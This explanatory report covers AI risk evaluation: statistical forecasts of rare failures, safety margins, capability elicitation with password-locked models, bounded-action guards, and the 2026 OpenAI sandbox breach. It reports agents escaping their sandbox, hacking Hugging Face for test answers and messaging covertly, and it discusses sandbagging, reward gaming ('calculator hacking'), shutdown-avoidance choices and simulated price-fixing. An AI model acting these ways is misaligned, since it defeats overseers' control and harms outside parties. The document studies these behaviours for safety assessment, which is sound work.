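| Query | −log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.006 |
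| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 0.02 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 1. If p kept rising tenfold at each step, it would reach 1 at the top 1 in a million and then exceed it.

### Three measures of risk

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.02.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It measures how often users will send a query that routinely produces the behaviour. The line in the example gives about one query in 26,000 for a threshold of 1%, and one in 100 billion for a threshold of 50%.

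Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Under the fitted law, the 1,000 riskiest of the 100,000 queries have an average p of about 0.00054, so they should produce about 0.54 failures. The chance of at least one failure among them is roughly 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42%, and the other 99,000 queries raise that chance further. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

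### Forecasts of harmful instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the method they were testing fits a line to the top ten.

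| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, average error in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

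Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give a developer false confidence. Even a perfect estimate of the 1-in-n level would be lower than the actual worst query in 63% of deployments, since that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. The method's rate is 34%, so it usually errs on the high side. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this upward bias to the standard way of estimating how rare each of the top ten scores is, which on average makes the forecast rise too fast. A developer can't treat the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and other errors can outweigh it.

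Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated from the token probabilities without sampling. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that would indicate the instructions. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 3.

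### Misaligned choices

The same method can forecast the effect of system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application such as sales or medical advice. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 of them and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 two-choice questions. One answer to each question was misaligned, meaning that the model would seek power, avoid being switched off, or copy its weights or other important information elsewhere. Here p was the probability that the model chose that answer under a given system prompt.

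Forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, with average errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

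Jones and colleagues warn that answers to a small set of synthetic questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely. A model that picks "resist the shutdown" from two options might never resist during a real task, where resisting isn't offered as an option. It might also do something harmful that neither option describes.

### Where the line fails

The forecasts assume that somebody has named the behaviour in advance and can recognise it, that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. The experiments extrapolated by at most three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by six. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods,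 says it is inherently difficult to evaluate how well they extrapolate.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

A forecast can be too low if the tail curves upwards, so that the highest scores rise faster than the line. Evidence is mixed on how well a small test can reveal the tail's shape. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of answers from four open models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape of its tail considerably. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent change was about thirty times smaller. After Zhou rescaled the scores, the tails looked roughly like the Gumbel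 type. This gives Jones and colleagues some support, although toxicity scores for single answers are not elicitation probabilities.

The test set may also lack a rare kind of query. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line fitted earlier would still forecast a worst-query risk of 0.02, when the true value was 0.5. The 1,000 scores would not reveal the mistake, and fitting the line better would not correct it.

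Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. They also tried the method on an agent, a simple program that learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps. This reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent only to perform better reduced it about as much. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks, so the results don't show that a model would fail predictably on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

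Attackers violate the assumption about users in a simple way when they repeat the same query until the model fails. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng et al., 2026) forecasts this risk by fitting a curve to the success rates of different queries. An attacker who rewrites the query after each refusal is harder to model, because each new version depends on the model's earlier answers.

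### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Step 2 requires many answers when p is small. If p is 0.0001, a tester needs an average of 10,000 answers to see one failure, or ten million to see one for each of 1,000 queries. Importance sampling needs fewer because testers sample from an altered model that fails more often. They then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a failure that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

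*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used this method to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) trained the altered model specifically to produce the rare event. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the training included. Yang, Mittal and colleagues worry about agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments, but they tested small language models on events whose true probabilities they could check.

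Extrapolation can also work on a single query. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model with a version of it that no longer refused harmful requests. They measured how often various blends complied and extended the trend to the original model. This separated prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from those that would not, with up to 30 times fewer samples. The result tests how well the method ranks prompts, so it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri also suggest that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may reflect differences in harmfulness among the prompts in a collection more than variation in one model's answers. If so, a developer would have to check that the regularity holds for each new collection of prompts.

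These techniques require access to a model's weights or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only prompts and answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then 0.1% of all prompts produce an extremely long answer. The researchers applied the method to excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts from random numbers, and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

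### Rare behaviour and novel behaviour

All these methods deal with rare behaviour, which testers can define but seldom observe. Behaviour is novel if nobody has defined it, or if it depends on a use or setup that the test didn't include. It may be very common once people know how to produce it. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved many answers as soon as users adopted it.

A test on realistic queries can uncover some novel behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, stops them after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this method would have found "calculator hacking", a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its training objective,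 before that model's release.

The developer can then count each known misbehaviour and forecast its rate directly. Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 also involved calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from the simulation and a real rate of 35.2. The main cause appeared to be differences between the simulated and real environments, which extrapolating from the highest scores would not have corrected.

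The audit also has limits. The researchers' formal prediction about novel misbehaviour covered only types that occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. The conversations came from people using an older model, so they contain few attempts at things that only the new one can do. If users later discover such an ability, they will send different queries.

In the chemistry robot case, GPT-4 had zero probability of operating laboratory equipment on any query until somebody connected the equipment. The elicitation score has no finite value when the probability is zero, so a test would have produced no scores to extrapolate from. Once the equipment was connected, a developer who knew about it could define the harmful actions, collect suitable queries and forecast how often the system would take those actions.

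## Can a safety margin cover abilities nobody has found yet?

Forecasts of rare failures only work for behaviour that testers have already defined. A safety margin appears to require less advance knowledge. Engineers who are unsure how heavy a load will be make a beam stronger than they expect to need, and the extra strength helps no matter what causes the additional load. A developer could similarly apply safeguards before a model's measured abilities reach the dangerous level. But engineers decide how large a margin should be using information about beams that developers don't have about models.

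### Load and strength

Take a floor beam, with invented figures. The average load on beams of this kind is 60 kilonewtons (kN), and they break at 100 kN on average, which leaves a margin of 40 kN. Loads have a standard deviation of 6 kN and strengths one of 8 kN. If the two vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(6² + 8²) = 10 kN,

so the margin is four standard deviations wide. If both follow a bell curve, about one beam in 32,000 will break. With twice as much variation in both, the same 40 kN would be only two standard deviations, and about one beam in 44 would break.

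Engineers can subtract the load on a beam from its strength because both are forces. They know how much each varies because they have broken many beams and measured the loads on many floors.

Testers score a model on measures such as the share of tasks it completes, but the dangerous level is usually described in words. For example, a model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Somebody has to decide which score matches that description, and there is no large sample of models on either side of the threshold to show how far off the decision might be.

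### Buffers in developers' policies

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer in 2023, under which a developer would treat measured abilities as a lower bound and restrict deployment before they reach the level it considers dangerous. The developer could lower the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of passed tasks that triggers restrictions. Their example is Anthropic's policy of that year, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

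A 10% pass mark covers some later improvements well. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a user who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding. The low mark doesn't help with tasks on which the unaided model never succeeds, such as operating laboratory equipment.

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for later gains in ability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. Developers must report their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A record of that accuracy would be the closest equivalent to the measured spread of a beam's strength, but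 to compile it, a developer would have to follow many old models for years after their release.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy matched levels of ability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that tests would give a warning before a larger model became dangerous. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale.

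The July 2026 version of the policy says Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Any margin then depends partly on how strong an argument reviewers demand, and outsiders will find that harder to check than a factor of six.

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins, but all twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. An engineer can judge whether one broken beam in 32,000 is too many because building standards set a target. Without a similar target for AI risk, nobody can tell whether a developer's margin is large enough.

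### Two enhancements worth five times each

Compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an enhancement as a multiple of training computation, can give a margin a common unit, although computation is only a rough guide to danger. Let D be the amount of training computation at which unenhanced models reach a dangerous level on some task. If users have two enhancements with gains of 5 each and the gains multiply, a model becomes dangerous at

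D / (5 × 5) = D/25,

so the developer must apply safeguards from that point. The answer depends heavily on how the enhancements combine:

| Assumption | Combined gain | Safeguards needed from |
|---|---|---|
| One enhancement | 5 | 20% of D |
| Two that overlap completely | 5 | 20% of D |
| Two that overlap partly | 6 | 17% of D |
| Two that multiply | 25 | 4% of D |
| Three that multiply | 125 | 0.8% of D |

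Suppose a developer allows for two enhancements and releases a model trained with just under D/25, without safeguards. If somebody then invents a third that multiplies with the others, the model will perform like one trained with almost five times D.

The developer could set a larger safety margin from the start, but customers would then have to accept refusals, filters or restricted access on models that might never have become dangerous. If each generation of models used five times as much computation as the last (an invented rate), a 25-fold margin would bring in safeguards two generations before the danger, and a 125-fold margin would bring them in three generations before.

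Enhancements overlap when they correct the same weakness. A calculator and a tool for running programs both prevent arithmetic mistakes, for example, so a model that has one may gain little from the other. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually well below the product, but few studies report results both separately and together. For the combination of cleaned scientific text and voting among many answers, they could estimate what the second enhancement added:

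| Benchmark | Gain from cleaned text | Gain with voting added | Factor added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science questions) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| OCWCourses (university-level problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 |

The largest figures come from a simple formula fitted to very little data, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of them implausible. Still, the benefit of voting seems to vary greatly between tasks. A developer who had measured the benefit on school arithmetic and included a factor of 1.2 in its safety margin would have been far off for university problems.

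Past enhancements are also a poor guide to how much the next one will help. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does well, which makes the typical gain look larger. But some enhancements only start to work on larger models, as with Toolformer, whose small versions struggled to learn to use tools at all. Measurements on current models may therefore understate the gains on larger future ones.

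### Measuring the worst case directly

A developer can reduce the margin it needs by including enhancements in its tests. If testers apply both of the fivefold enhancements, they measure the combined effect, including the overlap between them, and the margin only has to cover enhancements the testers lack. The fullest version of this approach is maximal elicitation, in which testers use every method they have to find the best performance the model can reach.

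Testers normally can't tell how close they have come to a model's best performance, because they don't know what that is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got round this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance with the password.

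Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the example answers came from a weaker model. The locked model did better than the weaker one but often stayed far below its hidden level of ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which testers fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

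The researchers also tried training without good examples, by letting the model attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model solved so few problems that there was little to reward.

These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover. The researchers had usually trained each model to perform its task well and then locked it, so the skill was probably easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The method also covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not those that depend on new tools or extensive further training.

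OpenAI used maximal elicitation in 2025 to help decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model. Developers of other open models had often reported how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests, but attackers can modify an open model so that it no longer refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed that the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

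Wallace and colleagues compared the modified versions, which OpenAI kept private, with its closed model o3 and with leading open models of the time. Overall, the modified versions were less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk in both areas. In biology, the modified versions were at most slightly ahead of the other open models. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing them substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the High level.

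The researchers did not modify the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier assessment of o3. Comparisons with existing models can also hide gradual change. If each of ten successive releases was 10% more capable than the best open model before it, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as capable as the best open model before the first, although no single step looked large. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when developers judge risk relative to their competitors.

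### When a search finds nothing

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability. For translation from French, "imitate a professional translator" is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a whole French dictionary is not. Testers can prove that a model possesses an ability by finding a reasonable prompt that works. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the right prompt may be one they haven't tried.

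How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that their methods would find it nine times out of ten if it did. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular ability, then search for it and find nothing. If their methods would find the ability half the time when it is present, the chance falls only to 11%. A developer could estimate this detection rate with password locking, which trains a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The developer would lock known abilities in copies of its model and count how many a separate team recovered without the password, though the result might not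 apply to abilities hidden in other ways.

Skill and money both affect the detection rate. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated its models' abilities, but it began to track such gaps and allowed more time between evaluations so that testers wouldn't have to rush. A developer also has to divide its effort among many abilities, while an attacker can concentrate on one.

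A model may also do worse in a test than it could. This can happen without any strategy. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The more serious possibility is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's true ability. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If a model recognised tests and underperformed in nine out of ten of them, the testers' detection rate would drop from 90% to 9%. A search that found nothing would then lower the chance of a hidden ability only from 20% to about 19%.

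A safety margin gives little protection against undiscovered abilities, because the developer calculates the margin from the measured score. A password-locked model scores like the weak model it imitates, so even a margin of five times that score may fall short of what the model can do.

Fine-tuning is a partial remedy because it trains the model to do the task well, but it requires good examples or a way to recognise good answers. Testers are least likely to have either when a model's ability exceeds their own. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that these assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. In its July 2026 policy,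 Anthropic added that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Even with skill and honest performance, today's testers cannot find an ability that depends on an enhancement nobody has invented, so their failure to find one leaves the 20% unchanged. They can only conclude that the methods they used, within their budget, did not bring out the ability.

### Closed models and released weights

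When a developer runs a model as an online service, the margin only has to last until the developer can react. Suppose new enhancements double a model's effective training computation every year, which is again an invented rate. A developer that reassesses the model after six months and takes another month to restrict access needs a margin of

2^(7/12) ≈ 1.5.

If the weights are public and people use the model for five years, the margin has to be 2⁵, or 32. For ten years, it has to be 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

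The gains may not continue for that long. Davidson and colleagues think some techniques, such as voting among answers, may give one-time gains, while tools and scaffolds probably have more room to improve. Nobody has established an upper limit on the total gain. An old open model also adds less danger once stronger ones are public, but this is not very reassuring if the stronger ones are above the dangerous level.

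A closed model's developer also has more options when it reaches the margin. It can filter requests, switch off features or limit how often customers use the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor use and respond in these ways may need smaller buffers. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer that expects a risk to become unacceptable soon must take measures in advance, which can include withdrawing or recalling the model.

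A recall does little once people have downloaded the weights, because they can keep their copies and train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues cite the lack of meaningful interventions after release as a reason to consider how much harm gpt-oss would make possible beyond what existing models already did. The most reliable safeguard for an open model is not to publish the weights. As a compromise, the Code suggests that the developer keep the weights private at first and widen access as it learns how people use the model. Users could then discover some of the unexpected abilities while the developer could still shut off access.

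A developer can recall even a closed model only while it controls every copy. Someone who steals the weights can keep improving the model indefinitely, so the Code generally requires developers to protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The developer also has to notice a new ability before it can react, and withdrawing the model will not delete a weapon design that a user has already saved.

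## Can limits on what a model may do replace knowledge of what it can do?

Testers can't rule out that a model has abilities they missed, but its operator can restrict what it can affect. A model with no access to a company's bank account can't make transfers from it, however skilled it is. Engineers use an envelope in the same way, keeping a system within the range they have shown to be safe even if they don't know in detail how it works.

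### Safety from a few outside measurements

Bloomfield and Rushby call such a range a viability domain. They compare protecting a reactor core, which takes only a few outside readings, to monitoring an animal's health through its temperature, breathing rate and heart rate.

A few readings are enough only if they reflect the dangers that matter. A dog with a normal temperature, pulse and breathing rate, for example, may still have a slow-growing tumour. Engineers also need a safe state to move the system into when a reading passes its limit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four system states: working normally, in error, in a safe or minimum-loss state, and failed with a loss. A good design returns the system from error to normal, or at least moves it to the safe state before a loss occurs.

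Carmakers define an operational design domain for each automated driving function. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2022), quotes 2017 US guidance that manufacturers should state where and under which conditions a function is meant to work, including road types and speeds. A motorway function might be limited to divided roads, speeds up to 95 km/h and snow-free weather. congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act* summarises a US Senate bill that would require manufacturers to publish these domains and ensure that their systems stay inside them.

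The car has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. According to the online guide *Operational Design Domain*, it needs a map and live evidence about the weather, the lanes and its own sensors, with enough margin to respond in time. The response depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver must resume full control. A Level 3 car can ask a person to take over, but it must reduce the risk itself if nobody does. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop, without relying on a driver.

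A car can still cause an accident inside its operational design domain, so Bloomfield and Rushby's viability domain for cars combines that domain with the work on hazards in normal operation that ISO 21448 covers.

### A simple controller in reserve

Software engineers use a similar approach for controllers that are too complex to verify. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller runs a machine and a simple, trusted one takes over if the machine gets too close to a limit. The researchers demonstrated an early version on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps upright, and invited the audience to put bugs in the control software. The audience's changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

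A guard decides which commands a machine may carry out. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but the guard can still calculate what state it would leave the machine in. The guard rejects the command if that state might be unstable and otherwise allows it.

Take a warehouse cart heading for a wall, with invented figures. If the cart travels at speed v, its brakes respond after t seconds and they slow it by a metres per second every second, it needs

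v × t + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. With t = 0.5 and a = 2, the cart needs 6 metres at 4 metres per second and 8.75 metres at 5 metres per second. If it is 8 metres from the wall, the guard can allow the lower speed and must reject the higher one. Engineers have to know the brakes and the floor well to make this calculation, but they can know nothing about why the complex controller chose either speed.

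The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs better over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers understand well after decades of use. Under Sha's rule, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle.

Sha sets three conditions for such designs:

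- Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them.
- The simple component must run in time.
- The simple component must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for.

### Limits for a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent order spare parts through its purchasing system. The table gives a possible set of limits, again with invented figures.

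| Limit | What the system measures | What counts as crossing | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which function, supplier and account each request involves | A request for anything not on the list, such as editing a supplier's bank details | The system refuses, and nothing changes |
| Spending caps | The full cost of each order and the day's total | An order above €2,000 or a total above €10,000 | The order remains a draft, and an employee takes over |
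| Isolated execution | The connections that the agent's programs try to open | Any connection except to the purchasing system and the model | The program stops, and the agent loses its login |
| Human approval | Whether a named employee has approved this exact order | An order with a new supplier, or a change after approval | The order waits, and expires after two days |
| Guard on actions | Price and quantity, compared with contracts and past use | A price 10% above the contract, or more than three months' supply | The guard blocks the order, and a fixed reorder rule covers essential parts |

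The spending cap limits how much money the agent can commit, whatever its abilities, provided it can't change the cap. If employees review all orders every five working days, the agent can commit at most €50,000 between reviews.

How well the cap limits spending depends on its details. With only a limit per order, the agent could place 100 orders of €1,990 each. If the daily limit applied to each copy of the agent separately, ten copies could spend €100,000 a day. The cap also has to include future payments, since a service at €500 a month with a minimum term of five years costs €30,000.

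Hospitals have a similar problem with pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Sha describes the patient as a component that nobody can verify. The pump has to be safe even if the patient presses the button far too often.

Human approval is harder to scale. If the agent proposes 300 orders a day and an employee spends two minutes on each, the checks take ten hours. If only 15 orders require approval, they take half an hour, but the company then relies on its other limits for the remaining 285. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval, as with a Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond. In the table, the order expires.

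Stopping an agent that buys parts isn't always safe, because a factory that runs out may have to close a production line. A simple reorder rule can take over, such as ordering 100 filters from the usual supplier whenever fewer than 40 remain. The rule will miss bargains, but employees understand it, much as engineers understand the 747's control laws, and have probably used something like it for years.

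### Why text is harder to limit than pressure

The pressure in a reactor rises through every value between normal and dangerous, so an automatic shutdown set below the limit leaves time to act. But text can become harmful in a single step. Changing one digit can send a payment to a different account, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract clause.

For a continuous variable, Sha and colleagues define the safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operation and damage, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. For a system that changes in steps, they define it as the number of hazardous states the system must pass through before damage occurs. A child-proof medicine bottle has one such state, in which somebody has pushed the cap down but hasn't yet opened the bottle.

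The company could count steps in the same way. To send money to a fraudster, the agent might have to register a new supplier, obtain approval for an order and confirm a false delivery. But if it could also edit an existing supplier's bank details, one edit might be enough. The safety margin is the number of steps in the shortest route, so the company can calculate it only if it knows that route. A more capable agent may find a shorter route that the designers missed.

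Simplex also relies on engineers being able to observe and control the machine's state. The purchasing system records orders and payments, but not what a supplier has understood from an email or what the agent has agreed with a competitor. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a simulated business, although the model had earlier described the practice as unethical. A purchasing agent could agree with a rival buyer that neither will pay more than €40 for a part. Every order would stay under the spending cap, and the company's costs might fall.

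### Harm without a rule

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for tasks where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. Sha's example is sorting a list. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program and want to use a fast one they can't verify. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. This works for any sorting method, including sorting by hand.

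For some of the purchasing agent's work, the company can make the agent choose a supplier, a part and a quantity from fixed lists, and a simple program can check each choice. The program rejects everything outside the lists, so the company doesn't need to list possible harms. But the program also blocks useful actions that the company failed to list.

Other work is much harder to check. If the agent writes a program to match invoices with deliveries, a reviewer has to decide whether the program also does something else, which can be as difficult as writing it. The company could use a second language model to review the program, which might detect harms that nobody had described to it. But the company would then have to find out what the second model misses, which is the same problem it had with the first. Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that engineers can assure much more strongly than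 the component they protect, and a second language model doesn't meet that requirement.

Bloomfield and Rushby also found that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned such architectures. Developers responded to risks mainly by adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

### The sandbox at OpenAI

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond limits their developers thought they had set. Both companies were testing how well the models could hack by asking them to attack practice targets. They had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so they relied heavily on the test environment to contain the attacks.

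OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the limits the company had assumed were in place. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were supposed to have no general internet access and, in most settings, no contact with each other. They could install software through an internal service, which had limited internet access of its own.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but in July the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software service and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to their test, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel.

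The software service was part of the intended design, so a wrong setting doesn't explain this failure. The design may have been poor. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, an executive at LangGuard AI, who called the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some tasks required software packages and that an internal service reduced direct contact with public sites.

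People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after an outage, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI first detected the activity that led to its investigation on 19 July.

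This boundary failed Sha's conditions in two ways. The agents could corrupt a component that the isolation depended on, and the response came too late. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI also found that the agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and scaffold from its consumer product. The rate could fall more than 100-fold. Even so, if a hypothetical 10% of agents tried to break out without the instructions and scaffold, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.1% still trying, or about one in a group of 1,200.

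The tests also lacked a good safe state, because an agent with an impossible task had little reason to stop. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Similarly, a purchasing agent needs an acceptable way to report that it can't find a part, or it may look for one somewhere it shouldn't.

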